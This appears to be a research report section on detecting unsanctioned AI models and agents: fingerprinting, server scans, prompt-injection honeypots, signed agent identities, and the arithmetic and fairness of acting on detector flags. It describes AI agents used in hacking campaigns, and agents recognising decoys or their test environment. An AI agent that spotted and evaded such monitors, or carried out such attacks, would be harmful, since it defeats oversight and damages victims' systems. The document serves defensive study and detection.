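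Sellers can also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. If one request in ten goes to it, there is a 43% chance that none of LLMmap's eight questions will reach it. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that would be very surprising from the advertised model at any reasonable setting. The researchers collected data from 26 honest services to see how much they vary. They report that other tests that allow for the same variation had no power to detect a 10% substitution from 200 requests.

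### An audit of unofficial resellers

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to commercial models, often in countries where the developers don't offer them. It found 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. The study ran LLMmap on 24 models sold by three of the services, and 11 did not match the advertised model. Some of the models sold as GPT-5, for example, looked more like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

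To estimate the error rates, Zhang and colleagues set up three honest services and three dishonest ones. LLMmap wrongly flagged honest services in 3% of trials and missed substitutions in 5%, while Model Equality Testing had rates of 4.7% and 18.7%. At a 3% false positive rate, 24 honest models would produce fewer than one mismatch on average, so chance doesn't explain the 11 mismatches. But six services are too few to represent a whole market. The fingerprint may also have been wrong in two cases, where a model sold as GPT-4o-mini matched the larger GPT-4o and one sold as GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5, because a seller who wanted to save money would not make those substitutions.

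Passing the test did not guarantee quality either. All three services' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the correct model, yet they scored about 37% on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues could not determine the cause. They treat a fingerprint match as evidence of a model's identity, not proof, and say that a mismatch does not establish what the seller intended.

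### False claims

A developer can also use a fingerprint to falsely claim someone else's model. If claimants could choose their secret questions after a model is released, they could search a rival's model for a question with an unusual answer and say they had planted it. *Instructional Fingerprinting* acknowledges that ruling this out may require a trusted third party, who could, for instance, record the questions before release. Chain&Hash cryptographically ties the answers to the questions, so a claimant cannot freely pick convenient answers later.

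Someone might also alter a model's weights to match another developer's fingerprint. *SELF* (2025) tested its weight-based method against this by fine-tuning Llama 2 to resemble an unrelated Qwen model. Llama 2's fingerprint moved only a little towards Qwen's, and the model became much worse.

The operator of a service can also gain by misrepresenting which model it runs. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) reports that a weaker model can pass as a stronger one in fingerprint audits. A fingerprint that matches an approved model is therefore not enough to show that a system is sanctioned, just as a watermark is not enough because it can be forged.

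### What counts as the same model

A regulator that withdraws approval from a model and wants to find the remaining copies must decide what counts as a copy. Fine-tuned versions clearly descend from the original, although some may behave very differently. A merged model has two or more parents. Zhu and colleagues found that StripedHyena-Nous-7B probably shared some components with Mistral-7B but not others, so there is no simple answer to whether the two are the same model.

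Distillation is harder to classify, because a model trained on another's output may learn its abilities and habits without inheriting any weights. Zhu and colleagues count such a model as independent. A test based on output could reach the opposite conclusion, since the watermark that te Lintelo and colleagues put in open weights passed to models trained on the watermarked model's text. Neither test is wrong, so a rule that bans "derivatives" would have to specify whether it includes distilled models.

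Even with unmodified weights, a model's answers can differ from one company to another. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compared pairs of companies that offered nominally the same model at different numerical precision. Using eight answers, it distinguished the two versions of Qwen3-235B perfectly and those of DeepSeek V3.2 with an AUROC of 0.67. The companies differed in other ways too, so precision may not be the cause. A fingerprint library therefore needs examples from several honest hosts, or its users may mistake a change of host for a change of model.

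### From a model to its operator

A reliable identification is still useful. A defender can learn which weaknesses and abilities to expect, a developer can learn that someone may be breaking a licence, and a customer can use it as grounds to complain. But a fingerprint, like a watermark in open weights, is the same in every copy of the model, so it can't show who is running a particular copy. Of the 17 shadow APIs, 15 gave no transparent information about their operators, and fingerprinting the models did not identify those operators.

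In January 2024, an anonymous user published a model called Miqu-70B. Zhu and colleagues' test later linked it to Llama 2-70B with near certainty. According to Xu and colleagues, the chief executive of the French company Mistral disclosed that Mistral had developed Miqu and that an employee of one of its customers had leaked it. The test could not have revealed either fact.

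## Finding unsanctioned deployments and agents online

Investigators have to find a service before they can query it for a fingerprint test. They can scan the internet for model servers, set out decoys for agents to attack, look for behavior typical of agents in traffic and public posts, or consult the records of companies that sell computing power and access to models. Scanning has the widest coverage but reveals little about who is responsible. Company records can lead investigators to a person, but they cover only that company's customers.

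### Scanning for model servers

Many people who run open-weight models on their own machines use Ollama, a free program that loads a model and answers requests from other software. By default, it accepts requests only from the machine it runs on. Changing one setting opens it to the internet, and anyone can then find it by sending a standard request to one address after another and seeing which ones reply the way Ollama does. The reply can include a list of installed models.

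SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, searched for such servers with Censys, a company that scans the internet. Its report *Silent Brothers* gives a cumulative total of 175,108 hosts in 130 countries over 293 days, but far fewer were online at any one time. The scans made 7.23 million observations, or about 25,000 a day, so on an average day they found at most a seventh of the total. More than a third of the hosts appeared only once, while a core of about 23,000 produced three-quarters of the observations.

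Most of these deployments look ordinary. The most common models had 8 to 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer, whereas the strongest open-weight models are far larger. Nearly half the hosts advertised that their models could use tools, but this does not show that anyone had connected tools to them. SentinelLABS counted at least 201 hosts running standard instructions that tell the model to drop its safeguards. Those 201 are only about 0.1% of the total, so someone using the scan to find dangerous systems would have to sort through many harmless ones.

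A scan misses any server that keeps Ollama's default setting or is behind a firewall, so it mostly finds servers whose owners made a mistake or saw no reason to hide them. The owner of an exposed server may also be a victim, since criminals can run their own work on it for free, and traffic from a home address looks like a person's. SentinelLABS could not classify the network type of 16% to 19% of hosts, depending on the method.

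The scan also intruded on privacy. To find the 201 hosts, the researchers examined system prompts, the standing instructions that operators give their models, on machines whose owners may not have known that anyone could access them.

### Decoys that test their visitors

A *honeypot* is a decoy system that attracts intruders and records what they do. Palisade Research's decoys imitate a badly secured server. Automated attacks will find such a server whether or not AI is involved, so Palisade uses two tests to pick out the AI agents. First, the decoy's replies contain instructions meant for a language model, a technique called *prompt injection*. An ordinary attack script ignores them because it cannot understand text. A person could read and follow them, so the second test measures response time. Palisade counts a visitor as a confirmed agent only if it follows the instructions faster than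 a person would.

By December 2025, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* had recorded 16,629,593 interactions. Fourteen passed the first test, which marked them as potential agents, and three of those also passed the second. The 14 came from only seven internet addresses, and two neighbouring addresses accounted for six of them, so there may have been fewer than 14 separate agents.

The rate of potential agents did not rise during that time. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, Palisade's account of the first three months, reports seven potential agents and one confirmed agent in 7,584,034 interactions. That is about one potential agent per 1.1 million, compared with one per 1.3 million afterwards. These counts end before the AI hacking campaigns that became known in the summer of 2026.

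The three confirmed agents are a minimum, because the tests miss some. An agent that ignores instructions hidden in what it reads will look like a script, and one that takes a minute to respond will look like a person. If agents followed the hidden instructions on a tenth of their visits and answered quickly enough on half of those, three confirmations would imply about 60 visits. The network was also small, with decoys at ten internet addresses, according to *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), Palisade's paper on the project.

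Decoys can collect an innocent person's data, even though they have no legitimate users. SANS ISC's *The Coding-Agent Trap* describes a decoy model server that an outsider had found and added to a "free" AI service. Someone's real coding agent connected to the decoy and sent it session history, details of the agent's working directories and output from its file system.

### Traffic, timing and public posts

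Organisations can also look for agents in their own network traffic. The security company Tenable recommends watching for rapid requests to one service after another, mass password testing, and parallel scans of several connected systems within minutes of a break-in. Fast recovery from a mistake is another clue. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* cites an agent that worked out why one of its steps had failed and sent a corrected version within 31 seconds.

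These signals show a defender what a visitor is doing, which is often enough to justify a closer look, but not which model is involved or whether anyone has approved it. Tenable also warns that agents' traffic closely resembles legitimate security testing. The method works only on monitored networks, can miss an agent that works slowly, and requires detailed logs of what employees and customers do.

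Some agents leave public traces. In September 2026, researchers published a report on AI agents that had been posting on websites. Within hours, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, was sharing sites the report had not mentioned. He had his own AI agent study the published data and look for the same odd names and repeated phrases elsewhere. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), he belongs to a volunteer group called Swarmchasers, which says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class.

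This is a small working example of one AI system quickly finding others. But most of the finds were a handful of posts, much of the activity has no independent confirmation, and the volunteers have not traced most of the new sites to any company. The method also depends on agents posting in public and repeating themselves. Searching public posts is less intrusive than logging private traffic, though a person with unusual phrasing could come under suspicion.

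### Records held by companies

A hosting company knows who pays for a server, when it runs and which addresses it contacts. It does not ordinarily inspect what its customers run, and a customer making heavy use of graphics processors could be running a language model or rendering an animated film. A company that sells access to a model can know much more, because it receives the requests sent to the model.

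Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found signs that a hacker it was investigating had tried OpenAI's coding tool. By the time Unit 42 contacted OpenAI, OpenAI had already disabled an account it believed was linked to the hacker. OpenAI's safeguards had refused some requests, and its safety systems had flagged the repeated attempts, which an outside scan could not have connected to an account.

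A customer can weaken this link by buying access through an intermediary, as the same hacker did for OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools. The model's provider then sees the intermediary's account, and the intermediary may not keep useful records, or may refuse to share them. SentinelLABS also points out that a cloud provider can shut down a customer's server, but security teams usually have no contractual or legal authority over a machine in someone's home.

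Inspecting requests to a model is potentially the most intrusive of these methods, because people send chatbots medical questions, business plans and drafts of private letters. A provider has to process everyone's requests to find a few criminals.

### Models on private hardware

None of the four methods is likely to find a model that runs on its owner's computer behind a firewall. Scanners get no response from it, and it won't encounter a decoy unless it connects to other machines. Its requests and answers stay on the local network, so no outside company has a record of them. The owner may have downloaded the weights from a public website months earlier and bought the hardware for games.

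The model becomes visible to outsiders when it acts on the outside world, for example by sending messages or connecting to someone else's server. Even then, they see only the action and an internet address, which may belong to an intermediary. They therefore usually cannot detect a dangerous agent before it first contacts a possible victim.

### The campaign against Taiwan

In July 2026, attackers used AI agents against Taiwanese government systems. The Israeli security company Dream described the operation in August after recovering an archive of the agents' working files. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the archive contained 1,395 files and recorded 12 waves of attacks over about four days, with up to eight agents working at once. By Dream's count, the agents compromised 85 government accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel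 records. They also probed a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies.

Blanchard and Satter (2026), in *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*, report that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs also detected an "abnormal attack" in July and that its cybersecurity institute began issuing alerts on July 20. Tenable dates the campaign to July 1–4, so the first alert came 16 days after it ended.

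The ministry confirmed that the attacks came from overseas and combined manual work with agents such as OpenClaw. It did not name China. News coverage often wrongly says that the ministry confirmed a fully autonomous attack, as in the title of SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026). The detailed account of what the agents did comes from Dream, which declined to share its data with Reuters. Tenable calls the operation "near-autonomous" because people still chose the targets and put the system together. It also notes that no second security company has corroborated a link to a particular Chinese state body.

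It is also not publicly known which models the agents used. According to Lagonsin, Dream referred to "public AI models" without naming any. SecureWorld describes such systems as built on open-source models, and Tenable lists DeepSeek among the tools common to the groups it compared, but neither cites evidence from the archive that identifies a model. The two programs Dream named, Hermes and OpenClaw, are *agent frameworks*, which give a model tools and tasks and can work with many models. The agents may have used a downloaded model, a commercial service or both, so it is unclear whether an unsanctioned system carried out the best-known AI attack of the year.

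### The agent that exposed its operator

Unit 42's case is better documented because the agent made a mistake. A Chinese-speaking hacker was directing a Hermes agent through Telegram. In response to one command, the agent started a file server in the hacker's home directory instead of a separate folder. This put the whole workspace online, including tool settings, passwords for AI services, lists of targets and logs of the agent's work. The hacker had otherwise been careful, emptying folders after use and turning off local storage of some conversations.

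Unit 42 used the logs to separate the agent's work from the hacker's. The agent chose targets, looked for known flaws and changed its plan when an approach failed, but none of its attacks succeeded. The confirmed damage, including data taken from three organisations, came from the hacker's manual attacks. Unit 42's figure of more than 460 targets covers both kinds of attack, so it does not measure what the agent could do alone.

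The agent's main model was DeepSeek, whose weights anyone can download, but the hacker used DeepSeek's own online service, so the company received the requests and had a chance to notice them. A rule that treated every DeepSeek agent as an unsupervised private copy would have misclassified this one.

Researchers have since found similar operations in much the same way. In September, the security company Hunt.io described a campaign against Asian governments after finding five exposed workspaces. *Chinese-Speaking Hackers Use Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek AI Agents* (Kathir, 2026) reports that Hunt.io linked the servers through a shared network address. The operators could switch between Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek without changing the rest of the system, so losing access to one would not necessarily have stopped the campaign. *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments*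 (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that in November another company, CloudSEK, found an exposed server with records of a Hermes agent, running mainly on DeepSeek models, that helped spy on Central Asian governments.

At least three of these four discoveries depended on attackers leaving their files open to the internet. The known cases therefore over-represent careless operators and cannot show how many careful ones there are.

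### Whether many more decoys would help

Unit 42's logs give some idea of how many decoys it would take to catch an agent. The agent found 25,209 Chinese systems running a particular program, sampled about 100 and probed about 40. If D of the 25,209 had been decoys and the agent had chosen its 40 at random, the chance of it probing at least one would have been

P = 1 − (1 − D/25,209)⁴⁰

This is 1.6% with ten decoys and 80% with 1,000. A large network of decoys could therefore catch agents that search widely, but it would do little against an attacker who has already picked a single target.

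The forum post *we need a lot more rogue agent honeypots* argues for setting up decoys while few rogue agents exist, so that researchers know what normal activity looks like. Some decoys would be obvious traps and others much subtler. The decoys could offer things that a runaway agent would want but most businesses would not, such as computing power without identity checks. If the obvious decoys caught agents and the subtle ones did not, the agents would probably still be unsophisticated. A jump in activity a week after a new open-weight model is released would be an early warning about that model.

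The main objection, which the post raises, is that a capable agent would recognise the decoys. If the agent in the example avoided 90% of the 1,000 decoys, the chance of catching it would fall from 80% to 15%. Adding more decoys of the same design would not help much against an agent that had learned to recognise it, so variety matters as well as number. Readers of the post added that public discussion of honeypots may end up in the training data of future models. Operators can reduce this risk by publishing what their decoys catch while keeping the locations and designs secret.

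Some evidence supports the objection. AISI found that an agent could work out who ran its test environment. Each time the researchers hid the clues it had used, it found others. But the researchers were prompting it to look, and an agent busy with another task may be less suspicious.

Other evidence suggests that many current agents would be easy to fool. The agents in Hunt.io's case accepted a false report of a security flaw and ran more than 27 failed tests based on it, the kind of behaviour that decoys exploit. The agents used against Taiwan were more careful. SecureWorld reports that they identified and discarded seven false findings. Decoys are also improving, and those that use a language model to write replies can keep an AI attacker engaged much longer than those with fixed replies.

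More decoys seem worth having, mainly because they would reveal clumsy agents now and show whether such agents were becoming more common. Low activity on the decoys would be harder to interpret, since it could mean that there were few agents, that they were looking elsewhere or that they had learned to stay away.

### Recognising approved agents instead

A website can avoid the search altogether by asking approved agents to identify themselves. It keeps an *allowlist* of verified operators and treats everyone else as unknown. Agents have long announced themselves by putting a name in each request, but anyone can copy a name. Web Bot Auth, a scheme developed through the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that writes many internet standards, replaces the name with a cryptographic signature:

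1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one.
2. For each request, the agent's software uses the private key to sign a short statement that includes the website's name, the current time and an expiry time.
3. The website uses the public key to check the signature and looks up the operator on its allowlist.

A valid signature shows that someone with the operator's private key recently signed a request to that website. A copied signature soon expires and does not work on another site. Unlike a text watermark, a signature is no harder to detect in short messages or code, and nobody can forge one without the private key.

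The signature on an agent's request identifies the operator but not the model. A company could sign requests from an agent that runs on a downloaded model, and a website might accept them because its owner trusts the company. The signature also doesn't show what the user intends. An approved agent can carry out a harmful task under a valid signature, and so can someone who has stolen the key.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, much as each aircraft has its own registration number as well as a model name. The ID would link to information about the system, such as its safety certificates or whom to contact if it malfunctioned. This would help investigators trace an incident to a particular deployment, which a model fingerprint cannot do. It would also create a new privacy problem, because websites that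 shared IDs could follow a user's agent from one site to another.

An allowlist gives little information about visitors who are not on it. On a public website, many of these visitors will be people, just as people write a lot of unmarked text. An agent can also use an ordinary web browser and pass for a person.

The result is different for a service that only software uses, such as a system through which agents place orders with one another. If every approved agent signs its requests, any unsigned request comes from an unapproved agent, and the service can refuse it without finding out what sent it. This would also turn away hobbyists and small firms whose agents are harmless but unregistered, so whoever keeps the list of approved agents has considerable power over who can take part.

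## Deciding when a flag justifies action

When a watermark test, classifier, fingerprint or traffic monitor raises a flag, someone has to decide how to respond. That decision depends on the detector's error rates, how rare the targets are, and how much harm a mistaken response would do.

### Rare targets and wrong flags

Suppose a detector examines a million items, 1% of which are targets. It catches 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of everything else.

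| | Items | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 10,000 | 9,500 |
| Everything else | 990,000 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 19,400 |

Precision is 9,500/19,400, or 49%, so slightly more than half of the flags are wrong. The general formula is

precision = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

where b is the base rate, t is the true positive rate and f is the false positive rate.

Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% leaves 990 wrong flags and raises precision to 91%. But if only one item in 10,000 is a target, the same detector produces about 1,000 wrong flags and 95 right ones per million items, and precision drops to 9%. Catching all 100 targets would barely change that figure, because most of the flags come from the other 999,900 items.

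Base rates vary enormously. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. At that rate, the first detector above would have a precision of 97% if it only had to detect whether AI helped write a page. Agents that attack servers are much rarer. Palisade's decoys recorded 14 potential agents in 16.6 million interactions, so a detector with a 0.1% false positive rate would have raised about 16,600 false alarms to find at most 14 agents.

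In 2023, Vanderbilt University did a similar calculation and switched off the AI detector from Turnitin, a company that sells plagiarism-detection software. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) recounts that the university had put about 75,000 papers through Turnitin in the previous year. At Turnitin's stated false positive rate of about 1%, 750 papers would have been wrongly flagged.

That estimate assumes every paper is honest. Do, who runs an education technology company, also cites a survey in which the share of British undergraduates who put AI text straight into their submissions rose from 3% in 2024 to 12% in 2026. If those were shares of 75,000 papers and a detector caught 95% of the AI text, 75% of its flags would be correct at the 2024 rate and 93% at the 2026 rate. But the number of wrongly flagged papers would fall only from 728 to 660. The survey counted students, so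 the true shares of papers are probably lower.

Errors also add up when a detector examines the same person's work repeatedly. The applicants in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* each submitted at least five essays. In the 2022 cycle, whose deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release, Pangram labelled 2.8% of the essays "AI" or "mixed", but 11.9% of applicants had at least one such essay. The problem is worse for an automated monitor. If it checks an honest agent 1,000 times, with a 0.1% false positive rate and independent errors, it has a 63% chance of flagging the agent at least once.

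The percentage a detector displays is not precision either, and its meaning can change. Spero (2025), in *What to do when a student submission is flagged as AI*, explained on Pangram's website that a 99% score meant 99% confidence that AI had written some of the text. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer writes that the percentage now stands for the share of the text that AI seems to have written, and complains that many readers take "100% AI" to mean complete certainty. Unlike a share of the text, a confidence score is a probability, but it will mislead if targets are much rarer where someone uses the detector than its developer assumed.

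### The threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that a flag is right, B the benefit of acting against a real target, and C the cost of acting against anything else. Acting is worthwhile on average when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

p > C / (B + C)

If a wrong action does 20 times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95%. Neither the 49% detector nor the 91% detector meets it.

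Each possible response has its own threshold. The ratios below are invented, but a quickly reversible action will usually do less harm than an irreversible one.

| Response to a flagged server | C divided by B | Act if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the operator for an explanation | 0.05 | 5% |
| Limit its connections for a day | 1 | 50% |
| Cut it off until an appeal succeeds | 20 | 95% |
| Erase it | 200 | 99.5% |

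On these figures, a flag from the detector with 9% precision justifies a question, and one from the detector with 91% precision justifies a temporary limit. But precision is an average over all flags, so p should usually be higher when the score is far above the detector's cut-off rather than barely past it, or when other evidence supports the flag.

The rule can also justify drastic action on weak evidence. If the benefit of stopping a dangerous agent were 100 times the harm of wrongly shutting down a server, the threshold would be about 1%. A defender with the 9% detector could then shut down 1,000 innocent servers to stop 95 agents, and the benefit would still exceed the harm. During a severe attack, that may be the right choice. But the people who estimate B often want to act, and their mistakes harm people who have no say in the decision.

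The formula measures B and C against doing nothing, but an investigator can often check further before acting. If checking takes an hour, acting immediately prevents only the damage the agent would do in that hour, which may be small. I think this is the best reason to treat most flags as grounds for a closer look, even when the suspected threat is serious.

### What a second test adds

Suppose an investigator runs a second test on the 19,400 items flagged in the first example, and this test catches 90% of targets and wrongly flags 1% of other items. It will keep 8,550 of the right flags and only 99 of the wrong ones, which raises precision from 49% to 99%, but the number of targets that escape rises from 500 to 1,450.

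Confirming a flag with a second test works only if the second test does not repeat the first one's mistakes. If both react to the same feature, such as simple vocabulary, the second will confirm many of the first one's false alarms.

| False alarms that the second test repeats | Wrong flags left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 99 | 99% |
| 10% | 990 | 90% |
| 50% | 4,950 | 63% |
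| 100% | 9,900 | 46% |

In the last row, a flag raised by both tests is slightly less reliable than a flag raised by the first test alone, because the second test removed some correct flags and none of the wrong ones.

Real detectors fall at both ends of this table. Visokay and colleagues ran two very different detectors, the open version of Pangram and Binoculars, on 1.77 million English pages from before 2022. The two detectors wrongly flagged 5,278 pages in common, compared with the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent.

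*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English exam. All seven wrongly flagged the same 18 essays as AI-generated. Their false positive rate averaged 61%, so independent errors would have produced about three unanimous mistakes at most. Most of the detectors relied on the same underlying model, GPT-2, so an essay that one detector scored as predictable was likely to get a similar score from the others.

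Two detectors can miss the same AI texts without wrongly flagging the same human ones. On one benchmark, the commercial Pangram 4 missed 36% of the AI texts that the open version had missed, but only 4% of those it had caught. So a clear result from both is weaker evidence of human authorship than it seems. But in a sample of pre-2022 pages, Pangram 4 flagged none of the 1,593 that the open version had wrongly flagged. Anyone who combines detectors should measure both kinds of overlap.

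For confirming a flag, a different kind of evidence is usually safer than another detector that reads the same words. That evidence might be the draft history of a student's essay, or records of a suspected rogue server's connections to a victim. An essay's vocabulary doesn't affect its draft history, so the two are unlikely to mislead an investigator for the same reason.

### Whom detectors wrongly flag

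An average false positive rate can hide large differences between groups. Visokay and colleagues set the open version of Pangram to give 1% false positives on benchmark text, but it wrongly flagged 4.5% of English web pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. With the other numbers from the first example unchanged, precision would be 18% for the English pages and 3% for the bilingual ones, rather than the 49% that an investigator relying on the 1% figure would expect for both.

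The best-known evidence of bias comes from the 91 TOEFL essays. The seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of them, compared with about 5% of 88 essays by American eighth-grade pupils. Both samples were small, and the writers differed in age and subject as well as in language. But Liang and colleagues also tested the likely cause, limited vocabulary, by having ChatGPT rewrite the essays. Enriching the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays lowered the average rate to 12%, and simplifying the American essays raised it to 57%. Detectors that flag predictable text will tend to flag anyone who writes with a limited vocabulary, and a learner could avoid a false accusation by using AI to enrich their wording.

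Do's essay, published in August 2026, still opens with the 61% figure, which does not describe the best current detectors. *AI-written admissions essays* tested GPTZero and Pangram on real applications to an American master's programme from before ChatGPT was in use. GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay for 0.8% of applicants, counting only its high-confidence "AI" verdicts. Pangram did so for 0.3%, counting its plain "AI" label. The paper found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or those who had taken an English test. With so few errors, a modest difference between groups would be hard to see, and applicants to a competitive programme probably write better English than most learners. Still, a bias close to the size Liang and colleagues found would have been obvious.

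Many free detectors remain much worse. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 open detectors on 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native writers, each paired with a version edited by a native speaker. On manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, false positive rates ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for a simple measure of word predictability. A detector that flags everything is useless for any group of writers, so the highest rates show badly chosen thresholds more than bias against non-native writers.

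The paired versions are more informative, because the author and the content stay the same while the style changes. Editing lowered the false positive rate of a detector called MAGE from 16.7% to 7.6%, but raised that of Fast-DetectGPT from 25.2% to 31.6%. The increase would not be expected if detectors simply penalised non-native English. The paper's tables give different sizes for these changes, but the same directions. The study included no commercial detectors, and one of its authors works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts. Even so, it suggests that each detector has to be tested to find out which writers it will treat unfairly.

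Other groups have received less attention. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) compared about 60,000 Reddit posts from autism forums and general forums. OpenAI's 2019 detector flagged 1.9% of posts by probably autistic writers and 1.5% of the others. When all posts were cut to 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. The posts from autism forums were not more predictable on average, so predictability does not seem to explain the difference as it did for the TOEFL essays. The detector is obsolete, and some of the posts may have been AI-written, so it is unclear whether current products have the same bias.

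### Accusations and appeals

Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, submitted a history essay in November 2024. Turnitin gave it an AI score of 100%, and his professor gave it a zero and reported him. Newby denied using AI and sent the university results from two other detectors that had classified the essay as human-written. The university found him responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. His parents hired a lawyer after learning that a second alleged offence could mean expulsion, according to CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins*.

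In January 2026 a state court annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. The judge's decision, Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, gives four main reasons:

- The professor had later emailed Newby to express surprise that the system treated him as responsible by default, and had encouraged him to contest the finding. The judge held that this undermined the accusation.
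- The university had not let Newby consult an adviser of his choice, as its own rules required.
- The official who handled the case had not considered the results from the other two detectors.
- The same official had issued the finding and decided the appeal.

The decision stops short of finding that Newby did not use AI to cheat, although CBS News reported such a finding. It also does not rule on whether Turnitin is reliable. Newsday reports that Adelphi defended the detector in court as "reliable, accurate and an important tool" and said that the professor had also considered the essay's content. The two favourable results were not strong evidence, since detectors often miss AI text, but the university's mistake was to ignore them.

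The case is unusual because American courts have been reluctant to overturn schools' decisions on academic integrity (Plagiarism Today, *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit*, 2026). Most students will therefore depend on their university's own procedure, which can work. Wallace (2026), in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*, reports that a student at the University of Houston-Downtown successfully appealed an F for allegedly submitting AI-generated work.

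Going to court can expose a student's private information before any ruling on the facts. A University of Michigan student sued in February 2026 after the university put her on probation for allegedly using AI in her papers. She argues that readers could mistake writing traits related to her disabilities for signs of AI. In July a federal judge refused to let her sue anonymously, according to Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026). To clear her name in court, she would have to be publicly identified as someone accused of cheating and disclose her mental health conditions. The judge has not yet decided whether the discipline was wrongful.

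Some universities have stopped using AI detectors in academic integrity cases. Washington State University cancelled Turnitin's AI detection in February 2026. *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software* (Davis, 2026), a memo to its instructors, lists Colorado State University and the University of California, Berkeley, among those that had already barred the tool from such cases.

Publishers and editors are relying more on detectors. Semafor's *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram* (2026) credits Pangram with helping to end a lucrative book deal and exposing AI use at The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal. *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* (Duke, 2026) describes a doctoral student at Southern Methodist University who lost a contract after an editor alleged that AI had written portions of the book. The allegation may have been true, but a writer in that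 position usually has no formal appeal, and the loss can be far greater than a failed assignment. *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that writers who say editors falsely accused them often have to guess what triggered the flag.

Nobody can calculate a false positive rate from these cases, because people who admit to using AI or quietly accept a penalty rarely make the news.

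### A fair procedure

These cases, together with the arithmetic, suggest a procedure for anyone who acts on flags:

1. Before using a detector, publish its error rates on the kind of material it will examine, including the rates for groups that it may treat differently. Estimate how many wrong flags to expect each year.
2. Look for corroboration from another kind of evidence.
3. Have a person review all the evidence, including anything that points the other way.
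4. Tell the people affected what the accusation is and what it rests on, and let them respond before any penalty. If waiting would be dangerous, act temporarily and tell them at once.
5. Give any appeal to someone who took no part in the first decision.
6. Choose a response that the strength of the evidence can justify, and prefer one that is easy to undo.

Do proposes similar rules for universities, including that a score alone should never prove misconduct and that the student should not bear the burden of proof. LCW's *Court rules that university must expunge record*, a law firm's comment on the Newby case, also stresses that a different person should hear the appeal.

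The first step requires a large sample of material that certainly contains no targets. Do cites a study of 160 genuine student assignments that found no false positives, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.9%. Text written before ChatGPT provides plenty of certain negatives for tools that detect AI writing. Old network traffic can serve the same purpose for tools that detect AI agents, but it cannot be used to measure how often a tool mistakes an approved agent for an unapproved one.

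A human reviewer who just rereads the text adds only weak evidence. *AI-written admissions essays* reports an experiment in which five admissions officers judged essays, half of which GPTZero had classified as human and half as AI. Of the essays that the officers thought were probably AI-written, GPTZero had classified 68% as AI, so their suspicion roughly doubled the odds that an essay was AI-written. In the first example, a reviewer like this would raise precision from 49% to about 67%, compared with 99% for the independent second test. A reviewer who has already seen the detector's score may add even less. Human reviewers are most useful for gathering other evidence, such as drafts or logs, and for hearing the accused person's explanation.

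### Open-weight users blocked by mistake

The same procedure should protect people who run open-weight models, but it is harder to apply to them. SentinelLABS' scan found 175,108 servers, of which at least 201 were running instructions that tell the model to drop its safeguards. If those 201 were the only targets, a scanner with a 95% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate would flag 191 of them and 1,749 other servers. About nine in ten flagged operators would be hobbyists, researchers, small firms and others with no such instructions on their servers. Some of the 201 may be harmless too, since a security researcher might have good reasons to study a model without safeguards.

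The first difficulty is giving notice. Unlike a university, which knows its students' names, a scanner finds only an internet address. The company that assigned the address can usually identify the customer and forward a message, but home internet addresses change, so a slow investigator may block someone else. Any block should therefore come with a notice explaining the reason and how to contest it. The block should also expire after a short time unless someone renews it on fresh evidence, because an operator who never receives the notice cannot appeal.

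Operators may also find it hard to prove their innocence. A student accused of using AI to write an essay can show drafts, but a clinic that runs a model on its own machines to keep patients' records private would have to reveal those records to show what the model did. An independent examiner could inspect the logs and report only whether they support the accusation. The examiner would need to check what the deployment did as well as which model it ran.

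Whoever runs the blocking system also needs a way to learn from its mistakes. Counting successful appeals misses wrongly blocked operators who give up or move to another service. A better check is to investigate a random sample of blocks, whether or not anyone complained. If 200 investigations found 40 harmless deployments, precision would be about 80%, and whoever runs the system should stop using it for any action that requires 95% precision.

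## Investigating a suspected AI system with other AI systems

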